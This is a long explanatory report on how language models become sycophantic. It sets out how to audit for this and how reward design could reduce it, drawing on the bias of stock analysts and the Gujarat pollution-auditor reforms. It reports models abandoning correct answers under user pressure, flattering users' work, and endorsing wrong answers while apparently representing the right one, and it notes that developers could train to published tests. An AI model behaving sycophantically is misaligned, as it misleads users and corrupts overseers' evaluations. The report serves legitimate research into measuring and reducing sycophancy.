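Naveed and Fain added a default model to the comparison. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with three different sets of standing instructions and with none. The "objective" version put accuracy first and held its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The "soft-sycophantic" version was supportive and criticised only gently, while the "hard-sycophantic" version agreed even at the expense of the facts. In a test where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, 82% of the objective version's final answers were correct, compared with 60%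 for the default, 45% for the soft version and 9% for the hard version.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the default.

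Training on these ratings would therefore push the model away from the objective version, but a developer would gain little by making the default more sycophantic. One likely reason is that the default was already very agreeable. On three tests of opinion, it sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. However, the study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small advantage for the sycophantic versions.

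The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of opinion. Participants never had to choose between a true answer and a false one, so the results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version may also have scored badly because of its tone. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied the tone of the reply separately from whether it supported the user. Support raised the ratings, but a warm, human-like style made little difference. This makes it less likely that a friendlier tone alone would close the gap, although the experiment didn't test different ways of politely disagreeing.

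In another 198-person experiment, people used the four versions to improve their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions. Approval can therefore be higher or lower than usefulness warrants, so an audit that collects ratings should also measure the results users get.

### Finding where in training the sycophancy arose

A model trained on ratings may have learned sycophancy from another part of its training. Its original training text contains plenty of polite agreement, and the example answers that developers train it to imitate may contain more. A tester can trace the cause by running the same tests on copies of the model saved before, during and after each stage of training.

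Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy through the reinforcement learning stage of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. As training went on, the model more often gave biased feedback on a user's text and repeated a user's mistakes. But it was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training had contributed. The result also shows a weakness in the reward, because a reward that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it during this stage.

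Comparing a model before and after a training stage measures the combined effect of everything that changed during that stage. A cleaner design keeps the candidate answers fixed and changes only the reward model used to choose among them. For each misconception, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then used different reward models to select the best one.

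On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which always preferred a truthful answer if there was one, still chose a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, apparently because none of the candidates corrected the user. The difference of about 50 percentage points comes from cases where the reward model chose a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

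The same reward model did reduce this kind of sycophancy compared with picking an answer at random, and it reduced some other kinds as well. That fits the later finding that the reward tilt favours agreement on a minority of prompts. The practical lesson is to compare a reward model with the best available alternative, because a test that only checks whether sycophancy went up or down would have passed this one.

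### Whether the model has the right answer

Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked for distortion by comparing an analyst's recommendation with the same analyst's forecast. The simplest version of this comparison for a model is to ask it for the same information in two ways. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems whose authors each assistant could name when asked directly. They then attributed each poem to the wrong poet and asked the assistants to analyze it. The assistants frequently repeated the false attribution without correcting it.

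This shows that the assistants could have given the right name, but not that they had retrieved it while writing the analysis. A busy person might make the same slip by not stopping to check. In a variant, the tester asks the model for a numerical probability in a separate conversation, then compares it with the confidence its ordinary answer conveys to a user. Botas and colleagues warn that the two can differ for reasons unrelated to sycophancy, because stated probabilities depend heavily on how the tester asks for them. The tester should therefore check whether the gap grows when the user states a belief.

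Researchers can also look inside the model, which has no equivalent in the study of analysts. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for many true and false statements, without any user's opinion, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. They then give the model a question and a user's wrong answer, and compare the probe's output with what the model writes.

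If the probe still identifies the right answer while the response endorses the wrong one, the model resembles an analyst who recommends a stock while forecasting poor earnings. If the probe's answer and the response both move toward the user's answer, the model is closer to the Canadian financial advisers who bought the expensive funds they recommended. As with human advisers, the remedy depends on which case applies, because a better reward may be enough only if the model already represents the right answer.

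Probes can mislead in two ways. The classifier may have learned something that correlates with truth, such as how familiar a statement sounds, so the tester should include well-known falsehoods and obscure facts. The activations may also contain the right answer without the model using it. To check this, the tester can shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with truth and see whether the response changes.

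The four versions that Naveed and Fain built would be useful for testing probes. All four scored 53% to 54% on a broad knowledge test that included no user opinions, so the instructions to agree had changed how the model responded to pressure without changing its knowledge. A probe that can't detect distortion in a model instructed to distort is unlikely to detect it in one that learned to do so in training.

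Even clear evidence of distortion would not show that the model was trying to please anyone, because training can instil a habit of distortion without giving the model that aim.

### Tests with financial advice

*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) directly tests whether models pass on the bias of human financial analysts. Hu and Zhao collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked models to read each one as an investor and rate the stock bullish, neutral or bearish. The opening sentence gave the analyst's own rating, which the researchers kept, removed or replaced with a false one.

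GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time without the report's opening sentence and 94.6% of the time with it, so that sentence accounts for only about 7 points of the agreement. Most of the rest presumably comes from the body of the report, which the analyst wrote to support the rating. Models also moved toward the false ratings, although the rest of the report contradicted them.

The analysts were bullish on 72% of the stocks and bearish on only 0.3%. Hu and Zhao classified the same stocks by their later returns, which put 30% in the bullish group and 30% in the bearish one. When the models were shown the analyst's rating, they were right about 33% of the time, roughly the same as the analysts. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. This isn't sycophancy as defined here, because the models were following a document rather than a user. But a chatbot asked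 for a second opinion on an analyst's report may mostly repeat the analyst's opinion.

Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested eight models' deference to the user with financial questions that had known answers, many of which the models could find in company filings. They applied three kinds of pressure. In one, the user said the first answer was wrong and asked the model to try again. In another, the user also proposed a wrong answer. In the third, the prompt described user preferences, beliefs and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer. The table shows the share of correct answers on one set of questions for four of the models.

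| Model | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User proposes a wrong answer | User's profile favours a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

GPT-5.2 would have passed a test based on open disagreement, but its accuracy fell by 38 points when the pressure came from the user's profile. Adding similar but neutral background information had little effect, so the extra text was not the main cause of the drop. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the profile's influence in only 26% of its answers, so most users would have had no warning.

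The improvement to 91% when the user rejected the answer can hide correct answers that the model abandoned. The user objected whether or not the answer was right, so the model also got a second chance at questions it had answered wrong. An audit should count corrected mistakes and abandoned correct answers separately.

The profiles may also exaggerate the problem. If a profile says that an investor calculates debt in a particular way, a model that uses that method may be doing what the investor wants, and its fault is then in not mentioning which method it used. Some of the drop could come from cases like this, although the researchers wrote the profiles to contradict the correct answers.

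Consumer chatbots increasingly remember earlier conversations, which gives them information about a user's views without anyone deliberately supplying it. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research in which earlier conversation made models mirror a user's political views more, but only if it revealed something about those views. Users said the models inferred their politics correctly about half the time. A test that starts each question in an empty conversation would miss this effect.

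### How long a result lasts

Most published measurements describe models that people no longer use. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding expired if the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

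Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the finding that models abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. The tendency to praise whatever the user says they like had grown stronger. Sharma and colleagues had measured both tendencies in 2023. The two may have diverged because developers can easily check whether a model keeps a correct answer, and train it to do so, but have no such check for the quality of a poem. Queen and Zou's trends can't confirm this explanation, but they show that progress on factual questions is poor evidence of progress on feedback.

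An outdated finding can still hold for some models or under stronger pressure. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, ended up with the wrong answer on 40% of questions when Naveed and Fain's simulated user kept arguing. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran small fixed tests on models spanning four years. Whether a model held its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on its developer.

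Test results for a product can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT models in long conversations that invited them to encourage a user's delusions. It reports that one model's behaviour completely reversed within two months, even though the researchers used the same access point. Auditors should therefore date their results and repeat the test after each update.

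Test results can also depend on how researchers access the model. Most use the programming interface that companies provide for software developers, because it is cheaper and easier to control. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that companies commonly tune their consumer chatbots for warmth and rapport, which overlap with the behaviour that tests of social sycophancy measure. A good result through the programming interface therefore doesn't show that the chatbot most people use would do as well.

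### Choosing tests for an audit

The choice of test depends on what the model is for and what its users are likely to reveal. The table lists a starting point for several common concerns.

| Concern | Test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The model adopts users' factual beliefs | Prompts with different stated beliefs, both as questions and as tasks | Slope for each topic |
| It praises work that users like | The same text with the user's opinion changed | How positive the comments are |
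| It flatters everyone | Requests for advice, and both sides of the same conflict | Human judgments, and how often both sides win |
| It gives in to pressure | Repeated objections without evidence | Right answers lost, counted separately from wrong answers fixed |
| It uses what it remembers about users | The same question with memory empty, neutral and revealing | Accuracy, and whether the answer mentions the influence |
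| It has the right answer but withholds it | Direct questions in a separate conversation, and probes if the tester has access to the model's activations | Gap between the two, with and without a stated belief |

Every audit should include cases in which the user is right and has good evidence. Otherwise a model that rarely changes its answer will get the best score. Suppose one model changes its answer in 90% of cases when the user presents good evidence and in 10% when the user merely objects, while another does so in 15% and 5% of cases. The second changes its answer less often after a mere objection, but it also fails to change it in 85% of cases with good evidence, so the first is the better adviser.

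An audit with more questions can detect smaller problems. If a model gives in on 10% of 200 unrelated questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it is about 2. Asking 30 versions of the same question adds much less information than asking 30 different ones, which is why Botas and colleagues calculated their margins by resampling whole propositions. Adding a model to the Pander Score typically costs a few hundred dollars, so most developers can afford enough questions.

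The auditor should keep some questions private, because a developer can train a model to do well on a published test without making it less sycophantic elsewhere. Botas and colleagues keep an unpublished set of propositions for this reason.

When a test finds sycophancy, an auditor with access to the training process can run the same prompts on saved copies of the model to find the stage at which it appeared or grew. The auditor can then measure whether the reward, on average, favours agreement or correction on those prompts. If it favours agreement, the developer needs to change the reward or the people whose judgements it is based on. If it favours correction, the cause may lie in earlier training, or in a few sycophantic answers that score highly despite the average.

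## Changing who pays and who judges

When a reward favours agreement, one remedy is to take control of the reward away from the person who wants the agreement. US regulators tried this in 2003, when they barred investment bankers from decisions about stock analysts' pay. Researchers in India later tested a more thorough version with pollution auditors in a randomised experiment.

### The settlement with the banks

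In 2001 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating Merrill Lynch and its internet analyst, Henry Blodget. According to NYU's database entry on Merrill Lynch, the SEC later alleged that the firm's reports on five internet companies contradicted negative views its analysts had expressed privately. If the allegation is true, the reports were strategically distorted rather than sincerely optimistic.

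Ten large brokerages settled with regulators in 2003, and two more in 2004. The first ten firms' penalties and other payments came to more than $1.4 billion, according to *Securities Research* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office's review of the reforms for Congress. Regulators had alleged that bankers at some firms could influence analysts' pay, and so press them to promote companies whose business the bank wanted. Analysts had also pitched for deals and helped to sell them to investors.

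The settlement barred the twelve firms from tying analysts' pay to banking revenue. Bankers could no longer help set that pay, leaving the decision to research managers and senior executives outside banking. Bankers and analysts could communicate directly only in narrow circumstances. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that they often needed a chaperone from the legal or compliance department. The firms also had to fund independent research, according to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement*.

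The industry's self-regulatory bodies meanwhile adopted rules for all brokerages, including NASD Rule 2711. These rules were weaker than the settlement in some areas and stricter in others. Researchers could therefore compare the twelve firms with brokerages that faced only the general rules.

Neither reform stopped banks from basing analysts' pay on approval. Groysberg and colleagues had found that one bank tied analysts' pay to fund managers' votes, and a research manager can still do this without bankers' involvement. The settlement addressed only pressure from issuers, and a chatbot trained on user ratings has no equivalent of an issuer whose influence could be removed.

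### What happened to recommendations

In *Buys, holds, and sells* (2006), Barber, Lehavy and colleagues studied how brokerages distributed their ratings. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004) describes an earlier version of the work, based on 438,000 recommendations from 463 firms. At the peak in 2000, 74% of recommendations were buys and 2% were sells. By the end of June 2003, 42% were buys and 17% were sells.

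Most of this change came too early for the settlement to explain it. Buy ratings fell most sharply, from 60% of all ratings to 45%, in the second half of 2002, when Rule 2711 began requiring firms to publish the distribution of their ratings. Share prices had also been falling since 2000, so an unbiased analyst might have recommended fewer stocks anyway. A fall in buy ratings across the industry can't show whether affiliated analysts still favoured their banks' clients.

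Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared affiliated analysts with others. After the reforms, affiliated analysts were no longer more likely to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones.

Recommendations also became less informative overall. Many brokerages replaced five grades with three. Buy ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative. One plausible reason is that a neutral rating now covered both mediocre stocks and stocks that analysts would once have called weak buys. Similarly, a model could stop praising poor business plans and start giving every plan the same noncommittal review. It would do well on a test for flattery but be less useful to users.

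The best evidence on the settlement itself comes from *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017). Using data from 1998 to 2009, they measured how far each recommendation was above or below the median for the same stock. They compared affiliated with unaffiliated analysts, before and after the settlement, at firms that settled and firms that did not. A falling market should affect both kinds of firm, so it can't easily explain a change that appears at only one kind.

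According to Larocque's (2017) summary of the study, both groups of banks showed clear bias before the settlement. Afterward, the bias at the sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81%. It remained strong at the other banks, where affiliated analysts gave more positive ratings and fewer negative ones. Corwin and colleagues conclude that the industry-wide rules were largely ineffective at the large banks outside the settlement.

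This result is less favourable to the general rules than the one from Kadan and colleagues. The two studies defined affiliation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Corwin and colleagues counted banks as affiliated if they had sold a company's debt or advised on a merger, whereas earlier work focused mainly on share offerings.

The 81% figure doesn't isolate the effect of separating analysts from bankers, because the sanctioned banks also paid large penalties, attracted bad publicity and had independent monitors checking their compliance. Corwin and colleagues attribute the improvement to banks expecting worse consequences if they published biased research. The banks that settled were also not a random sample, and regulators may have chosen those with the most room to improve.

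The remaining bias at the sanctioned banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Their replacements showed none, and by the end of the period the bias had disappeared. At the other banks, old and new analysts were both biased. Changing the reward therefore worked partly by changing who did the job, or how the banks trained analysts. A developer who corrects a biased reward faces a similar problem, because the existing model has already learned from the biased reward. Restarting from a copy saved before the biased training may work better than adding a little corrected training at the end.

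The ban on linking pay to banking revenue also led many of the analysts ranked highest by *Institutional Investor* to leave the sell side, according to *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016). A study of analysts' top picks, described in *Institutional Investor*'s *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, found that recommendations improved after the settlement for institutional investors but not for retail investors.

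### The end of the settlement

On December 5, 2025, the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, subject to court approval. Judge Jennifer Rochon granted the request on December 16, according to NYU's database entries on Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

In its notice to the court, the SEC explained that the settlement had always anticipated later changes and that a newer regulation, FINRA Rule 2241, addressed the same concerns. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, adopted the rule in 2015 to replace Rule 2711.

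In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, makes the case for ending the restrictions. Rule 2241 keeps the main separation over pay. Bankers still cannot influence analysts' compensation, and firms cannot base it on contributions to banking. Bankers also cannot supervise analysts or review their draft reports, and analysts cannot solicit banking business. The rule covers more than 250 firms that were never part of the settlement. Firms must maintain barriers that protect analysts from bankers, though the rule doesn't require a chaperone for every conversation.

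The banks argued that the old restrictions had become pointless. A banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or listen silently while the analyst spoke with a company's managers. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda added, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, that the restrictions came from an enforcement action and had never gone through public consultation.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* against the change. By Cook's account, Levitt considers the remaining rules inadequate and the chaperones especially important. Levitt cited an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly solicited business for a 2014 share offering. Cook replies that analysts at several settlement firms broke the rules over the same offering, so the settlement had not prevented the misconduct. This fairly answers Levitt's example, but it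 shows only that both sets of restrictions could fail.

Corwin and colleagues' findings support Levitt's side better, since general rules did little at the banks subject only to them. However, their data end six years before FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which goes further than the rule they studied. Cook also has an interest in the answer as head of the body that wrote the replacement. Researchers can now test the effect of the change by checking whether affiliation bias returns at the former settlement banks while other firms' rules stay the same.

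### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The settlement excluded one interested party from pay decisions but left analysts dependent on their employers and clients. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform that went much further, working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

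Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the regulator. On paper, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

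Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees, or $480, for an audit. Most were textile plants, and taking and testing the samples at a typical one cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who made up the readings could charge less and give the plant a better result.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one with four parts.

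1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

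Near the end of the second year, the same colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old system. Auditors there had not been told to expect checks, so comparing the two sets of readings showed how they behaved when they thought nobody would check their work.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The repeat readings showed that only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

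Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some distortion remained. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just within the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the change did not come only from better auditors replacing worse ones. These auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution, but were willing to report it only where the arrangement rewarded them. Likewise, a developer who reforms the ratings for factual questions may not improve the model's feedback on essays.

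The plants also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because it issued closure warnings or had utilities cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just above it. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also increase the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

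### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the new system received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each one. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor, and the central fund stopped them from paying for a good result. Repeat checks made lying riskier, and the higher fee paid for real measurements and gave auditors more to lose.

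Auditors at plants in the new system reported higher pollution from the beginning, a year before their pay depended on accuracy, so the accuracy bonus can't account for the whole effect. Reported pollution rose again when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too. Both comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because the researchers didn't randomise the timing.

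Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when an outside fund pays the fee. If auditors are paid generously but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and invent the readings. If they are randomly assigned but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measurement, they can't do the job properly. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is only an argument about incentives, and a cheaper version of the package might have achieved almost as much.

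The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the extra monitoring and the plants' spending on pollution control. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the effect could shrink over time if auditors began colluding with the people who check them. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software across the state that assigns auditors at random. Plants again pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they no longer choose the auditor.

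### When the reader pays

Some credit rating agencies are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate, while others charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between companies can't explain the average gap. The agencies may have used different methods, but a fixed difference in method would not obviously grow with the amount of business at stake. The comparison is therefore evidence that issuers' money affects ratings. It doesn't show that investor-paid ratings are unbiased, since an investor who owns a bond may also prefer to hear that it is safe.

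User ratings of a chatbot already work like the investor-paid arrangement, because the person who receives the advice also rewards it. It protects the user from outside parties such as advertisers, but does nothing about the user's own wish to be right. Gujarat is therefore the better model for reducing sycophancy, because the people with a stake in the answer stopped choosing and rewarding the person who gave it.

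### Raters who did not write the prompt

The most direct counterpart in reward design is to have someone other than the person who asked rate the answers. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors mostly worked this way, so this requires no new training method.

Shapira and colleagues call labelling "author-coupled" when the person who supplies the prompt also rates the responses. They conjecture that this makes rewards and models more sycophantic than independent labelling does, because an independent rater is less likely to share the user's mistake.

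An invented example shows when this should help. Suppose raters who hold a false belief prefer an answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, while raters who know it is false prefer that answer 30% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder. The table shows what different groups of raters would reward, and how training would change a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time. It uses the earlier formulas with one answer of each kind and a β of 1.

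| Raters | Share who hold the false belief | Preference for the agreeing answer | Reward tilt | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the false belief | 100% | 80% | +1.39 | 50% |
| Strangers, when the belief is common | 60% | 60% | +0.41 | 27% |
| Strangers, when the belief is rare | 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 14% |
| Experts | 5% | 33% | −0.73 | 11% |

Independent raters favor correction over agreement when few people share the user's mistake. When most people share it, the raters still reward agreement, though less strongly than users would. Using independent raters should therefore help more with a personal error, such as a user's mistaken memory of a contract, than with a popular myth.

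Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and existing experiments bear on it only indirectly. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the raters had written the prompts themselves, and they were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In the separate experiment on misconceptions, crowdworkers judged prompts that the researchers had written, and they usually preferred the correction. This difference fits the conjecture, but it is weak evidence because the questions and answers also differed. Cheng and colleagues found that people with a personal conflict gave higher ratings to supportive replies, but did not have strangers rate the same replies.

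A direct test would keep the prompts and answers the same and change only the raters. One group would be the users who wrote the prompts, another would be strangers who share their beliefs, and a third would be strangers who don't. The developer could fit a reward model to each group's choices and compare how strongly each model favours answers that agree with the user. If the bias were similar for the first two groups, shared belief would be the likely cause. If it were much larger for the users, that would suggest people also reward answers for making them personally look right. Training a model on each reward would then show whether the difference affects behaviour.

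Strangers who rate answers know less than the user about what the user needed. A user who asked for help with a letter to a landlord knows whether the answer fits the dispute, while a stranger has only the prompt. Developers also have to pay these raters, whereas users often give feedback for free. Sending private conversations to strangers may require consent or the removal of personal details.

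### Raters who cannot see the user's opinion

A rater who doesn't know the user may still choose the answer that agrees with the user after reading "I think the answer is Yes" in the prompt. The developer can delete that sentence from the rater's copy of the prompt and leave it in the model's. The model can still agree with the user, but the rater has no reason to reward it for doing so.

Hiding the user's opinion from the rater is a variation on Prendergast's advice that a manager should hide an opinion from the worker. Hiding it from the model would be a stronger safeguard, but the model would then never learn in training how to respond when a user states an opinion. If it is hidden only from the rater, the model still trains on ordinary conversations.

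The answers themselves can reveal the user's opinion, for example if one begins "You're right" and the other begins "Actually, that's a common mistake". The developer would have to remove such phrases too, or ask raters to judge only the factual claims. Even then, a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer the wrong answer without knowing that the user would like it.

Hiding too much of a user's message from raters creates a different error. Suppose a user writes, "I think this plant is poisonous because the label says so." If the developer deletes the whole sentence, a rater may mark the model down for changing its answer in response to the label. The developer should remove only the statement of belief and leave the evidence. This is easy with test questions written by researchers, but harder with real conversations.

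Some requests can't be rated with the user's opinion removed. For example, someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly has to give their own side. For these prompts, a developer could show the rater both people's accounts, where they exist, without revealing which person was using the chatbot.

The developer can test whether hiding opinions is worth the trouble by showing the same answers to two groups of raters, one with the full prompt and the other with the user's opinion removed. If the two groups make nearly the same choices, the raters weren't responding to the user's opinion, and any remaining bias must come from something else.

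### Expert raters

Experts deal with the other half of the problem because they are less likely to share the user's mistake. They should help most with the harder misconceptions, where Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers did worst.

Raters who know an answer is wrong can still prefer it because it is kinder. Suppose, in the example above, that raters who know better choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time instead of 30%. A panel in which only 5% hold the false belief would then prefer agreement 61% of the time, and the reward would still favour it. Hiding the user's opinion from the experts addresses this preference, so using experts and hiding the opinion should work better together than either does alone.

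Specialists are expensive and scarce, and a developer needs different ones for medicine, law and engineering. They can also share the errors of their profession. The Canadian financial advisers who bought the same costly funds they recommended were experts in the ordinary sense, and a panel of them would have rewarded a model for recommending those funds. It also isn't clear who would count as an expert on a family quarrel.

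A developer can reduce the cost by having experts check a random sample of ordinary raters' work, as the Gujarat researchers had engineering colleges check auditors' work. For a data set the size of Ouyang and colleagues', checking 20% of the prompts would require expert judgments on about 6,600. The developer could then estimate how often ordinary raters reward answers that repeat a user's mistake, and retrain the raters or give their judgments less weight on topics where this is common.

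### Feedback from a model that applies written principles

A developer can also replace many of the human judgments with a model's. The developer writes a set of principles, for instance that an answer should correct a false premise and should change only in response to evidence. A second model receives the principles and two answers, and chooses the answer that follows the principles better. The developer then trains the reward model on those choices. Researchers at Anthropic described an early version in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI.

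Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this approach. If the bias comes from raters' preferences, judging by explicit rules avoids inheriting it. The rules also settle whether kindness should count when it conflicts with accuracy, a question human raters answer inconsistently.

However, the model that applies the principles has usually also learned from human text and human approval, so it may have the same bias the developer wants to remove. In Hu and Zhao's experiment, GPT-5 agreed with stock analysts more often when the report's opening sentence stated the analyst's rating. A judging model that reads the user's opinion could shift in the same way. The developer can test this by showing the judging model the same pair of answers with the opinion present, absent and reversed. If its choice changes, the model is responding to the opinion despite instructions to ignore it.

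The brokerage experience also suggests that written rules may not be enough. Affiliated analysts stayed biased at banks that were subject to the general rules but not the settlement. Similarly, a principle in a judging model's instructions affects training only as far as the model applies it. Finding out how far it does requires checking its judgments against independent ones.

Model feedback costs far less per comparison than human ratings, so a developer can cover many more topics and versions of each prompt. But errors become more serious, because a judging model may make the same mistake in every comparison, while a mistaken human rater affects only a small part of the data. Stronger optimisation will then favour answers that exploit the model's mistake. Using several judging models helps only if they make different mistakes.

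### Combining the changes

Each change removes a different reason for rewarding agreement, so the choice depends on which reason is present.

| Change | What it addresses | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who did not write the prompt | The user's stake in being right, and mistakes few others share | Popular misconceptions, kindness toward the user | Wages, privacy, less knowledge of the user's needs |
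| Hiding the user's opinion | Deliberate support for the user | The rater's own mistakes, clues in the answers | Editing, and the risk of removing evidence |
| Expert raters | Mistaken beliefs | Kindness, errors common to the profession | High fees and a limited supply |
| A model applying principles | Inconsistent human standards | Bias in the judging model | Writing the principles and checking the judgments |

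For factual questions, a sensible starting point would be to have a model judge the answers without seeing the user's opinion, and to have independent experts check a random sample of its choices. The experts should not know which answer the model chose, because they may defer to it. For personal advice, where the user's own account is part of the question, human strangers who have heard both sides of the story are probably a better standard than the user or a specialist.

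Users should still report whether an answer was clear, relevant and suited to their situation, because they know these things best. The developer can keep those ratings as a separate score and have someone else judge whether the user was right. In Gujarat, plants still let the auditor in and explained how their equipment worked, and lost only the power to choose the auditor and set the fee.

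## Changing what is rewarded and when

A judge can also get better advice by applying a different standard or by waiting longer before judging the advice. A fund manager might pay an analyst for accurate forecasts instead of welcome ones. A chatbot user might rate a recommendation after trying it instead of right after reading it.

### Paying for accuracy

Suppose an analyst believes that a company has a 60% chance of meeting its profit target, while the client would like to hear 90%. One way to pay for accuracy is to deduct a penalty, called the Brier score, once the result is known:

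penalty = (reported probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the company meets the target and 0 if it doesn't. The last column below is the average of the two penalties, weighted by the analyst's real belief.

| Report | Penalty if the target is met | Penalty if it is missed | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The analyst who says 90% does better if the company succeeds, but expects to lose 0.09 more overall. For any belief p and report q,

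expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part comes from real uncertainty, which the analyst can't change by reporting differently. The second part is zero only if the analyst's report matches their belief. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Many reasonable-looking penalties lack the property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, the analyst would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 60% and only 0.40 by reporting 100%, so the rule would reward people for claiming certainty.

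The analyst's other rewards can weaken the effect of a proper score. Suppose the Brier score has a weight of 0.7 in the bonus, and closeness to the client's preferred 90%, scored the same way, has a weight of 0.3. By the earlier weighted-average formula, an analyst who believes the probability is 60% does best by reporting 69%. Paying for accuracy reduces the lean toward the client but removes it only if nothing else in the bonus rewards agreement.

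### When only the best forecaster wins

Forecasters compete for a prize or a place in a ranking more often than they are paid for their scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example of how this can reward dishonest forecasts. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, another believes it has a 90% chance, and the one with the better score wins. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

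People do play these contests strategically. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then submitted the forecasts with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

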